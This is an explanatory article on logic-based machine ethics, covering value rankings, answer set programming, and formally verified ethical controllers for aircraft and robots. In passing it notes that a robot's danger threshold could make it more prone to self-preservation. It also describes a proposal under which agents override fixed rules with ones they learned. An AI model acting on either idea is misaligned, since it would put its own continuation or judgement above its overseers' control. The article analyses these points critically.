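# Logic-based machine ethics: ranking ethical theories and values, and testing the systems that do it

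## What logic-based machine ethics is and why its systems are hard to compare

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. In its logic-based branch, a designer writes facts and moral rules in a formal language, and a program derives from them what is right or wrong in a particular situation. Duties and values often conflict, so many of these systems also include a ranking that determines which prevails. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan complain in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026) that researchers have done much work on preferences between ethical theories and between individual values but have neglected shared tests, leaving no real way to evaluate or compare the resulting systems.

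The complaint applies to much of the field. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, classified 48 systems and found that logical reasoning was the most frequent technique. Only about 10% of the authors relied purely on learning, in which a program infers how to behave from examples or rewards. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, still describe logic as a prevalent choice for systems that start from stated moral principles, but they also record a surge in moral datasets and systems trained on them. Dennis and colleagues similarly report that logic dominated the early 2000s and that reinforcement learning (learning from reward and punishment) has become common more recently.

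Researchers still use logic because a person can read the rules and trace a conclusion back to them. However, as Zhong and colleagues point out, somebody has to encode all the relevant information by hand, and some papers stop at the formalisation without building a complete system. Hand-encoding also makes systems harder to compare, since two teams describing the same situation may well write down different facts.

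### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Both surveys adopt a distinction that the philosopher James Moor drew in 2006. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it to. A cash machine, for example, pays out the correct sum, though nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and reasons with them, as a chess program represents the board and computes legal moves. Moor's scale also has a level below these two, for machines that merely have moral effects, such as the robot camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. The top level is for full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentions and free will and can justify their judgements, and only humans currently qualify.

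Logic-based systems are explicit agents in Moor's sense. Dennis and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. They call an agent explicitly ethical if it can assess the moral qualities of its options, and implicitly ethical if it relies on an additional mechanism to identify and remove the wrong options. A separate module that filters a robot's plans by written moral rules could therefore be explicit in Moor's sense but make the robot implicitly ethical in Dennis and colleagues' sense. Moor's distinction is more useful here because it depends on whether people can find and read moral premises in the program.

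### From facts and rules to a verdict

Consider a robot that looks after a woman called Ana in her home. A very small moral program for it needs one fact and one rule, from which a conclusion follows:

```
fallen(ana)
call_help(X) ← fallen(X), not refused(X)
∴ call_help(ana)
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Under the rule, the robot ought to call for help for anyone who has fallen, unless the program can establish that the person has refused help. The program cannot establish this for Ana, so it derives that the robot ought to call. A fuller system takes many facts, many rules and usually a ranking, and returns a verdict on one action, an ordering of several options, or the action to perform.

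The facts may come from sensors or from a person who types them in. In a count by Tolmeijer and colleagues that also includes learning systems, 36% of the machines took cases already written in logic and 34% took real or simulated sensor data. About three in four needed a user to prepare the input in some way.

If the fact `refused(ana)` is added, the program no longer derives `call_help(ana)`. In classical logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Reasoning in which it can is called non-monotonic. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that such reasoning suits morality well because moral rules are defaults, which hold in the ordinary case and tolerate exceptions.

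Answer set programming, which many logic-based systems use, puts this kind of reasoning into practice. A program consists of rules of the form

H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

where H follows if A₁ to Aₘ are true and the program can safely assume the remaining items to be false. A rule with nothing to the right of the arrow is a fact. A rule with nothing to the left is a constraint, and it forbids the items on its right from holding together. A piece of software called a solver then computes every stable set of conclusions that the rules allow. Each such set is an answer set, and a program may have one, several or none.

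### Why an agent with several principles needs a priority

Designers often take the rules from one of three families of ethical theory. Utilitarianism, the best-known theory that judges acts by their consequences, holds that the right act produces the greatest overall well-being. Deontological theories hold that an act is right if it follows certain duties or rules, such as the duty to keep promises. Virtue ethics holds that an act is right if it expresses good character, such as courage or benevolence. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the three with a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an old man on the subway. The utilitarian approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, the deontologist because people have a duty to help others in distress, and the virtue ethicist because the woman showed benevolence and courage.

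An observer can infer little from this kind of agreement about which theory a machine contains. Even knowing the machine's rules may not be enough, because a rule utilitarian adopts whichever rules maximise well-being in the long run, and these could be the same rules that a Kantian derives from duty.

The theories can part company when a case is harder, but an agent that follows only one of them is not safe from conflict either. Suppose the robot holds two duties, to help the injured and to respect a refusal, and Ana has both fallen and refused help. Leaving out the names, the program might contain these lines:

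```
call ← fallen
refrain ← refused
← call, refrain
```

The robot ought to call and ought to refrain, but the constraint forbids doing both. Given the two facts, this program has no answer set, so the solver returns nothing the robot could act on. The designer can weaken both duties to defaults by adding "not refrain" to the conditions for calling and "not call" to the conditions for refraining. The solver then returns two answer sets, one in which the robot calls and one in which it refrains, and nothing in the program ranks one above the other.

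The program gives a single answer if the designer adds an exception to only one of the duties. An exception to the duty to refrain makes the program call for help, while an exception to the duty to call makes it respect the refusal. By choosing which duty has the exception, the designer ranks the duties. The three-line program for Ana therefore already ranked her refusal above her rescue, through the words `not refused(X)`, although it contained no list of priorities. Anyone comparing two systems has to look for rankings in such exceptions as well as in explicit orderings.

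Writing priorities as exceptions becomes unwieldy as the rules multiply. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a rule that must be followed strictly needs an amendment for every exception and can grow extremely long. Ordering the rules avoids this, but deciding the order is difficult and requires knowing all the relevant rules beforehand. The most familiar ordered set is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to prevent harm to humans, obey orders unless this conflicts with preventing harm, and preserve itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Under these laws the robot would presumably call help for Ana over her objection, because preventing harm ranks above obeying orders.

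Whole ethical theories can also be ranked this way. Some systems apply rules of duty first and use utility only when those rules conflict.

### Total, partial and lexicographic rankings

A ranking is total if it compares every pair of items, and partial if it leaves some pairs uncompared. An uncompared pair differs from a tie, which places two items at the same level, because the ranking contains no information about the pair's relative importance.

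Lexicographic comparison is the usual way to turn a ranking of values into a ranking of an agent's options. It compares options on the highest-ranked value and moves to the next value only if they tie, just as alphabetical order compares words letter by letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) writes the ranking of values as a sequence of criteria, C₁ ≫ C₂ ≫ … ≫ Cₙ, each of which an option either meets or fails. Option x is then better than option y exactly when x meets some criterion Cₖ that y fails and the two agree on every criterion above Cₖ.

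Suppose Ana has fallen behind a locked door and the robot has three options. It can call an ambulance crew, who would force the door but keep her condition confidential. It can call a neighbour, who has a key but is known to gossip. Or it can wait for the nurse who visits in the morning, which risks Ana's life.

| Option | Protects life | Protects privacy | Protects property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the ambulance | yes | yes | no |
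| Call the neighbour | yes | no | yes |
| Wait for the nurse | no | yes | yes |

Each option protects two of the three values, so counting them doesn't settle the choice. Under the total ranking life ≫ privacy ≫ property, the robot rules out waiting because it doesn't protect life, then chooses the ambulance over the neighbour because that protects privacy. It doesn't need to compare them on property. If privacy and property swap places in the ranking, the robot calls the neighbour.

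A partial ranking could put life above privacy and property but leave those two uncompared. Waiting would still rank below both alternatives. The ranking would not decide between the ambulance and the neighbour, so the system would need another rule, a human decision or a random choice. A test that accepts only one answer would count this as a failure, even if the designer left the gap on purpose because reasonable people disagree about whether privacy or property matters more.

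Lexicographic comparison is easy to state and to program. Zhong and colleagues describe a system by Grandi, Lorini, Parker and Alami that evaluates whole plans this way. The method's weakness is that lower values can never together outweigh a higher one. If the robot measured danger to life in degrees, the slightest extra risk would justify any loss of privacy, which few people would accept as a general policy for a home.

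### Obligation, permission and exhaustive checks

Some designers prefer deontic logic, which has vocabulary for obligation and permission built in. It adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that O(call) means that the robot ought to call. Permission and prohibition are defined using O. An act is permitted if there is no obligation to omit it, and forbidden if there is one. In the standard version, O(call) and O(not call) contradict each other, so conflicts of duties need special treatment here too.

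Dyoub and colleagues consider deontic logic suitable for ethical systems that resemble law, with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but unsuitable for theories that judge actions by their consequences. The second claim looks too strong, since they also report work by the philosopher John Horty on a utilitarian form of deontic logic.

Model checking instead automatically checks whether a system has a stated property in every possible run, whereas ordinary testing samples only some runs. An engineer supplies a model of the system and a property, for instance that whenever Ana has fallen the robot eventually calls help. The checker would report that the three-line program violates this property in any run where Ana falls and has refused help. The report does not show whether the program or the property is wrong. That depends on whether a refusal should outrank a rescue, and the checker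 has no information about this beyond what the engineer wrote.

### Two things to evaluate, and three kinds of output

The example separates two questions that "evaluate" can refer to. Conformance is whether a system correctly applies the ranking its designer gave it. Adequacy is whether that ranking is acceptable for the setting where people use the system. A care robot that ranks property above life could conform perfectly and still be unacceptable in any home, while a robot with an acceptable ranking could misapply it because of a programming error.

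Formal proof addresses whether a system conforms to its specification. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that it assumes the specification is correct and widely accepted, and so assumes adequacy. Zhong and colleagues add that even a verified program may go wrong at the lower level, where software controls the hardware. Dennis and colleagues say that validation in machine ethics has tended to focus on how well a system implements its chosen theory. They also ask how to determine whether its reasoning meets the needs of a particular society, but there are far fewer methods for answering that question.

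The systems also differ in the tasks they perform. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between judging the moral qualities of an option, comparing options, and choosing one. Their example is a chatbot that a user asks to make pornographic images of a former partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that this would be wrong, and a moral decision when it declines to produce the images although it could. A program can succeed at either judging or deciding and fail at the other. Most papers in the 2020 survey dealt with selecting or carrying out actions, while about 15% described systems that only judge and leave the action to a person.

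For Ana, a judging system might mark both the ambulance and the neighbour as permissible and waiting as forbidden. A comparing system would put the ambulance first and the neighbour second. A choosing system would call the ambulance, and an observer could not tell from that whether the neighbour was a close second or forbidden. The same ranking could produce all three outputs, but the choice alone is also compatible with several other rankings, such as one that puts privacy above life. Agreement on an action is therefore weak evidence that two systems share a ranking.

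Disagreement with a machine's choice is also hard to interpret. Dennis and colleagues point out that a person may reject the choice and still accept that the machine chose competently, provided the person understands that it used a different ethical theory or order of preference.

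## Principles ranked by the designer and checked by proof

People can accept a choice on those terms only if they can find out which ranking the machine used. If the designer writes the ranking down before anyone uses the machine, regulators and users can read it and argue about it while it is still easy to change, and engineers can try to prove that the program follows it. Nobody can check a human operator this way. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* that society trusts a pilot to disregard the rules of the air when lives depend on it, because human behaviour is hard to determine in advance. Engineers could write the same requirement into an unmanned aircraft and check that its program meets it, and a regulator could use the result as evidence when deciding whether to certify the aircraft.

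In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, the same four researchers (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) carried out this proposal by building an aircraft controller and verifying that it chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". The controller's top layer is a BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs (stored information about its surroundings), desires (long-term aims) and intentions (the aims it is currently pursuing).

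### An ethical policy for an unmanned aircraft

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the system's two main definitions. An abstract ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or to allow φ to become false. If φ stands for "no person comes to harm", the agent violates Eφ by steering into a crowd and also by failing to steer away from one. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨E, ⋗⟩, where E is a finite set of principles and ⋗ is a total order on them. Eφ₁ ⋗ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no worse than violating φ₂. Two principles may share a level. The policy for civilian flight is:

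do not damage property ⋗ do not damage self ⋗ do not harm animals ⋗ do not harm people

Harming people is therefore the gravest violation.

These principles are too general to apply directly. For example, moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. In their earlier paper, Dennis and colleagues therefore list the concrete outcomes that would breach a principle in each phase of flight. Each entry has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, φ is the outcome and i is a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

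The agent uses these ranks only when its ordinary plans have run out or are not working. The researchers assume that the ordinary plans are ethical and have already passed a check against the rules of the air. In an emergency, the agent sends its goal and the relevant principles, but not their ranking, to a separate planner, which returns new plans, each annotated with the principles it risks violating.

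Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of violations attached to plans p₁ and p₂. Plan p₁ is more ethical than p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

1. S₂ contains a violation of higher rank than every violation in S₁.
2. At some rank i, S₁ contains fewer violations than S₂, and at every rank above i the violations in the two sets match one for one.

If neither plan beats the other, they are equally ethical. (Condition 1 as printed mentions S₂ twice, but one of these should be S₁, since the condition is meant to compare two plans.) A plan with no violations beats any plan with violations. If every plan has violations, the agent can still choose one, because it may violate a principle when all the alternatives are worse. Arkin and colleagues' earlier "ethical governor" for military aircraft instead prohibited any plan it judged unethical.

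### A forced landing, step by step

In one scenario, the aircraft runs low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner returns three plans:

| Plan | Violations, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), breach of the 500-foot rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | collision with people (5), breach of the 500-foot rule (2) |
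| Empty public road | damage to critical infrastructure (4), breach of the 500-foot rule (2) |

Landing in the field with people has a violation at rank 5, and the other two plans have no violations above rank 4, so the field with people is worse than both under condition 1. The power-line field and the road match at rank 4. At rank 3 the power-line field has one violation and the road has none, so the road is better under condition 2 and the agent lands there.

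The result depends on how much detail the planner includes when annotating the plans. Dennis and Fisher describe a version of this scenario that uses only the four general principles. There, the power-line field and the road each violate only the property principle, so they would be equally ethical under the rule above.

One objection to the rule, as to any lexicographic comparison, is that no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher-ranked one. The agent also ignores how serious or probable a violation is, so it would choose a plan that was certain to wreck the aircraft and bring down a power line over one with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person. The designer could give likely and remote collisions separate entries at different ranks, or place several principles on one level, where the rule counts violations, but someone has to foresee the problem case to do either.

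### What the model checker examined

The earlier paper reports a check on a different scenario, in which an unknown aircraft flies straight at the unmanned one. The rules of the air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing also risks that, along with a collision with objects on the ground (rank 3) and a breach of the 500-foot rule (rank 2). The agent turns left and, when the intruder matches that turn too, returns to base.

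The model checker explored every order in which the agent might try these plans, with the intruder free to appear or disappear at any point. Dennis and colleagues wrote one property for each of the four principles, in this form:

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here □ means "always in the future", B means "the agent believes", and L is a list of φ and other principles at least as grave. The formula means that whenever the selected plan violates φ, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates something on the list. All four properties held. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the model. The researchers called this work preliminary and left open how well it would scale.

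The four properties are weaker than the comparison rule. After the failed left turn, the rule ranks the return to base above the emergency landing. If the agent chose the emergency landing anyway, all four properties would still hold, because both plans violate the rank-4 principle. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, which is the result they claim in the 2016 article.

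For the 2016 work they also checked a forced landing in which an empty field could be available. According to Dennis and Fisher, the model checker tried every combination of four plans: the power-line field, the field with people, the road and the empty field. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. This check provides a little evidence about whether the ranking is adequate, since the engineers first decided which landing they wanted and then tested whether the ranking produced it. But it compares the ranking only with their own expectations, in one scenario.

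In these checks, people wrote the properties by hand. Mermet's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* shows how to derive provable properties from the ethical rule that orders an agent's conflicting moral rules. This should reduce mismatches between the ranking and the properties engineers use to check it.

### What the proof depends on

The aircraft result establishes conformance if the annotations and ranking are correct. The researchers wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario, with the plans and annotations already in it, rather than building a general planner. If a real planner overlooked a cyclist on the "empty" road, the agent would land there and every property would still hold. The qualification about the agent's beliefs covers this kind of error.

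The ranking can also go wrong, as the earlier paper illustrates. Its general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but in the forced landing, critical infrastructure has rank 4 and the aircraft has rank 1. Either order might be defensible, but the paper doesn't discuss the change, and a model checker could report success under both.

In the other example, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left and risk hitting the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft is the gravest outcome, and the agent turns left. The printed program lists the four ranks in reverse, so an agent that followed it literally would continue straight ahead. This is probably a slip in the listing. Checking the program against a separately written property, with the principles in the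 intended order, would expose such a slip, but the reported check covered only the intruder scenario. Such a check would still miss a mistake that an engineer made in both the program and the property.

Inspection by other people should catch some of these errors. Dennis and Fisher reject the argument that a system is correct by construction, and needs no further verification, if the people affected can read its ranking and approve it. They cite a smart home that they and their colleagues programmed. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other conditions, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses energy. They expected that in a fire at night the home would turn on the lights and evacuate everyone.

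The program ruled this out because it counted a bad effect (the lights) as a means to a good one (safety). People could leave only if they could see, and they could see only if the lights were on. The total value was +9, but the ban on bad means applied regardless. Every line of the model looked reasonable, and the designers had missed the consequence. At first they could not agree on a fix. They now lean towards treating energy use as a further effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the causal chain leading to the evacuation. A readable ranking therefore still needs testing on scenarios, and the obvious test here is whether the home evacuates people in every fire, by day and by night.

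### Robots that simulate the consequences

Simulation can produce annotations that would otherwise be written by hand. A consequence engine is a component of a robot's controller that predicts the outcome of each possible action and uses explicit rules to select the most ethical action. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) programmed such engines as agents that a model checker could examine.

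*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested a more elaborate version on physical robots. They describe it as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. An ethical layer simulates the tasks that the rest of the controller proposes and can veto harmful ones. If every task would leave a human too close to danger, the layer generates new tasks, such as stepping into the human's path. It also logs its beliefs and comparisons so that investigators can reconstruct each decision.

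The robot ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. The researchers chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, not as a viable moral code. The robot compares two tasks first by how far they keep the human from danger, then by how close they bring the robot to its objective, and then by how far they keep the robot from danger. Practical rules about walking distance and waiting time settle any remaining ties.

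Thresholds make this ranking less strict. If two tasks both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from danger, the robot treats them as equal under the first law and moves to the next comparison. A negligible gain in human safety therefore can't override an order, which partly answers the objection to strict rankings. But within 1.5 metres, a difference of one centimetre still outweighs everything ranked lower. Setting the thresholds is also a moral choice. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for danger to the robot could make it more prone to self-preservation.

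The experiments used two NAO humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with one object marked dangerous and another safe. One robot stood in for the human. The five experiments tested:

- self-preservation;
- obedience at the cost of self-preservation;
- saving the human at the cost of self-preservation;
- saving the human at the cost of both obedience and self-preservation;
- saving the human with the extra rule about waiting time switched on.

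In the self-preservation experiment, the stand-in stayed still and the ethical robot's own objective was the dangerous object, but the robot walked to the safe object instead. Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration per experiment, which they describe as representative of several trials. The demonstrations are evidence that the mechanism can work on real hardware, but they don't establish a failure rate.

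For the proof, the researchers separated the decision module from the rest of the robot. They fed it every possible set of comparisons between two or three tasks. Under each law, one task in a pair could be better than the other, or the two could tie. Dennis and Fisher report that the robot selected a task that violated the third law only if all the other tasks violated the first or second. The proof does not cover the simulation, which assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards an object and does not know which objects are dangerous. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit and argue that engineers can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, though not that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

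A more recent proposal, *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025), drops all-or-nothing violations. It expresses ethical rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The program calculates a level of ethical risk and selects an action accordingly, which handles small risks more sensibly than a strict ranking does. Dyoub and Lisi check the rules by converting them into a Petri net, a graph of how one step enables another, and searching it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. But rules can pass this check and still have bad priorities, so it does not replace a proof that more serious principles take precedence.

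### Rankings over whole plans

The aircraft depends on a planner to report which principles each plan violates. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), the program computes this from a description of what each action does. Values are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Gφ means φ holds at every step of the plan, and Fφ means it holds at some step. A designer can also express conditions such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

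The designer sorts the values into sets Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with Ω₁ the most important. Let Satₖ(π) be the values in Ωₖ that plan π satisfies. Plan π₂ is better than π₁ if, at some level k,

Satₖ(π₁) ⊂ Satₖ(π₂), and Satⱼ(π₁) = Satⱼ(π₂) for every j < k.

In other words, the plans satisfy the same values at every higher level, and at level k plan π₂ satisfies everything that π₁ does and something more. If each plan satisfies a value at level k that the other doesn't, the definition does not compare them. Grandi and colleagues also give a version that counts the satisfied values at each level. It can compare any two plans and works much like the aircraft's rule.

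Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is quick but annoying, and dangerous near the operating theatre. Its values, in order of importance, are never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anyone. It also has two desires, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. A number that the researchers call the degree of morality determines where the desires fall in the ranking.

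At degree 3 the desires come last. Far from the theatre both plans are safe, so the robot chooses the less annoying one and asks the person to move. At degree 2, perhaps for an urgent delivery to surgery, the desires rank above avoiding annoyance. Both plans reach the destination, but only the horn avoids delay, so the robot sounds it. Near the theatre the robot asks at either degree, because safety still comes first. At degree 1 the desires would outrank safety, so Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to degrees 2 and 3.

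The ranking also makes choices easy to explain, because a single value or set of values always accounts for the preference between two plans. Comparing two given plans is fast, since the time required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But Grandi and colleagues prove that finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is detecting that no plan can satisfy all the values. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. A robot may therefore be able to justify its plan against every alternative someone suggests and still have missed a better one.

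Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried the system on a robot, and they acknowledge that it handles values poorly when a plan can satisfy them to a degree. They also assume that every action has a predictable result. Outside ethics, *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) addresses prioritised goals of this kind when outcomes are uncertain.

### Cases the ranking did not anticipate

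A designer who fixes a ranking in advance can't consider every situation in which it will apply. The aircraft system can cope with surprising events, such as an intruder that copies its turns, but only within contexts the designer has listed. Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft is always in exactly one known context. If two contexts overlap, one might rank φ₁ below φ₂ and the other rank φ₁ below φ₃. The agent then couldn't compare φ₂ with φ₃, so its total order would become partial. For unknown contexts, they suggest a separate agent that represents the context and reports which concrete outcomes would breach the general principles there, but they leave this to future work. Other designers use the context to select a whole ethical theory, which also requires someone to describe the contexts first.

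In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that proof before deployment is useful but insufficient for agents that acquire new knowledge and objectives, or that work alongside a changing set of other agents. She proposes that such agents also check themselves while they run. A designer specifies a sequence of events, a property that should hold after them and, optionally, a repair. If the property fails, the agent can correct its behaviour or replace one of its own components. It could also refuse to follow a rule fixed at design time if that rule conflicts with an ethical rule it has since learned for the context.

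Self-checks would catch some failures that the aircraft proof can't cover, because they check what actually happens. A designer still has to foresee what needs monitoring, and Costantini quotes the view that specifying these requirements is the main obstacle to using the technique. Allowing a learned rule to override a fixed one also gives up part of the original advantage, because regulators can't debate a rule before the system has learned it. Dennis and Fisher suggest a compromise for systems that learn their users' priorities. The system would store what it learns as explicit rules, repeat its verification against standard scenarios after each change, and flag any preference that seems to conflict with standard ethics. Someone would still have to choose the scenarios and decide the right answers.

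## Several ethical theories in one system, and rules for choosing between them

The smart home that would not evacuate its residents applied only the principle of double effect. Adding up the values would have led it to evacuate everyone, but that method can also recommend killing one patient for organs that would save several others. A designer who trusts neither method alone can include both as separate modules, run them on the same facts and specify what the system should do when they disagree.

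*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) defends this design on the grounds that any single theory will sometimes fail to rank one option above another, and that people get past such cases because they rarely rely on only one. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) adds practical reasons. A plan that several theories accept is likely to be acceptable to more people, a robot whose theories disagree can hesitate and ask someone, and designers can give different robots different moral outlooks. Lindner and colleagues treat the need for several theories as a claim to investigate, and they built the robot IMMANUEL partly to do so.

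### Running eight theories on the same facts

According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia claims to have been the first to model ethical rules in answer set programming, with versions of Aristotelian ethics, Kantian deontology and the political principles of Benjamin Constant. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) also used it in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, to run many theories side by side. They objected that earlier programs left the moral reasoning to the programmer. A program by Pereira and colleagues, for example, had a rule against intentional killing, but someone had to state for each action whether it would lead to an intentional killing. Every new dilemma or theory therefore needed a new program.

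Their own framework divides the work between four models:

- The action model simulates what happens after each available action.
- The causal model works out which later events are consequences of that action.
- The model of the good labels events as good or bad and gives them weights.
- The model of the right applies one or more theories, and marks each action permissible or impermissible under each of them.

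The distinction between the good and the right comes from moral philosophy. Stealing may be bad, for example, but some philosophers accept that it is permissible for a starving orphan to take an apple from a supermarket.

An action α is permissible when A, C, G, R ⊨ permissible(α), meaning that its permissibility follows from the four models A, C, G and R together. A and C contain no ethics, so every theory starts from the same account of what happened and why. In G, the weight of an effect is the number of people affected, multiplied by a weight for that group and a weight for the value at stake. The program subtracts the total weight of an event's bad effects from the total weight of its good ones.

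In simplified form, some of the rules in R look like this:

```
imp(actUti, A1) ← weight(A1, N1), weight(A2, N2), N1 < N2
imp(conduct, A) ← causes(A, killing)
imp(double, A)  ← causes(A, E1), causes(E1, E2), bad(E1), good(E2)
per(T, A)       ← action(A), not imp(T, A)
```

Under act utilitarianism, an action is impermissible if another action has a greater total weight. A code of conduct that bans killing excludes any action that causes a death. The third line expresses double effect's ban on bad means, and further rules exclude actions that are bad in themselves or do more harm than good. The last line makes an action permissible under any theory T unless the theory rules it out.

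The test case is a doctor choosing between three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. However, 30 of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the 30 patients it kills. Cures minus deaths come to −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. The doctor's only value is helpfulness, which curing displays and killing negates. The program returned these verdicts:

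| Theory | Alpha permissible? | Beta permissible? | Gamma permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Least bad worst consequence | yes | no | no |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | no | yes | yes |
| Act utilitarianism | no | no | yes |
| Rule utilitarianism | yes | yes | yes |
| Code of conduct against killing | no | no | no |
| Kantian rule | no | no | no |
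| Double effect | no | yes | no |

The least-bad rule permits only Alpha, which kills the fewest patients. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma, which has the highest total. Double effect permits only Beta, because Alpha does more harm than good and Gamma uses deaths as a means to cures.

Berreby and colleagues' framework assesses actions but does not specify what the agent does with the results. A vote would not help in this case, because four theories permit Beta and four permit Gamma. Its result would also depend on which theories the designer had included. Requiring unanimity would exclude every treatment. The code of conduct and the Kantian rule would presumably permit the doctor to treat nobody, but the program does not include that option.

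The theory of the good matters as much as the theory of the right. In a second run, the doctor cares about the right to life instead of helpfulness, and any event that involves people without violating that right counts as good. Patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged therefore now add to its score. The totals become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, and the act-utilitarian choice changes from Gamma to Alpha. So a user who knows only that a system is utilitarian can predict rather little about what it will recommend.

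Some of the modules are also rough versions of the theories. The Kantian rule forbids any action with an effect that involves people but isn't the action's aim, and the program counts leaving a patient unchanged as such an effect. The rule would therefore forbid a harmless treatment that cured 99 patients and did nothing for one other, even though it uses nobody as a means. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their translation is only one of many possible. A designer could replace this module, or the definition of a cause, and keep the rest. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) presents a newer treatment of causality in answer set programming, and gives the frequent conflicts between norms as one reason for using that technique.

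### A preference order over theories

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016), published a year before that framework, describes a judgement process that does include the final choice. The agent uses its beliefs and desires to work out which actions are possible and which it wants. It then applies two kinds of moral knowledge, value supports and moral rules. A value support links an action in some situation to a value; for example, giving to a poor person supports generosity. A moral rule, such as "killing a human is immoral", labels an action or a value.

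The system then applies a set of ethical principles to the results, and each principle classifies every action as right or wrong given what is possible, desired and moral. These principles are whole methods of decision, such as double effect, so they serve as ethical theories. The system selects the action using a total or partial preference order over the principles.

The worked example adapts a case that Constant put forward against Kant. A is hiding in B's house from C, a would-be murderer. C asks B where A is, and threatens to kill B for not cooperating. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants to avoid trouble with C. Three principles apply:

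- P1: if an action is possible and a moral rule or desire supports it, do it.
- P2: if a moral rule forbids an action, avoid it.
- P3: follow the doctrine of double effect.

| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | right | wrong | right |
| Lie | right | wrong | wrong |
| Refuse to answer | right | right | right |

B's order is P3 ≻ P2 ≻ P1, with lexicographic comparison. P3 rules out lying but ranks telling the truth and refusing equally, so P2 breaks the tie in favour of refusing. Without this tie-breaking, B could do either.

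This shows how the process works, but it doesn't test the order, because refusing satisfies all three principles and would win under any order. The result would be more disturbing if B had to answer. B would then betray A under any order, because telling the truth satisfies every principle that lying satisfies and one more. Constant held this kind of conclusion against Kant. The fault is in the verdicts to which the order is applied. Cointe and colleagues do not explain why telling a murderer where to find his victim satisfies double effect. Even if that verdict were changed to "wrong", telling the truth and lying would only tie.

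The order of the principles does matter in their program about Robin Hood. Robin wants to steal from the rich and to court Marian, and his moral rule favours generosity to the poor. Only Paul is poor. Robin's top principle requires an action that is possible, desired and moral, and no action is all three. The program therefore uses the next principle, labelled "dutNR", which selects giving to Paul. If dutNR were swapped with the principle below it, the program would accept stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian, and would have no basis for choosing between them.

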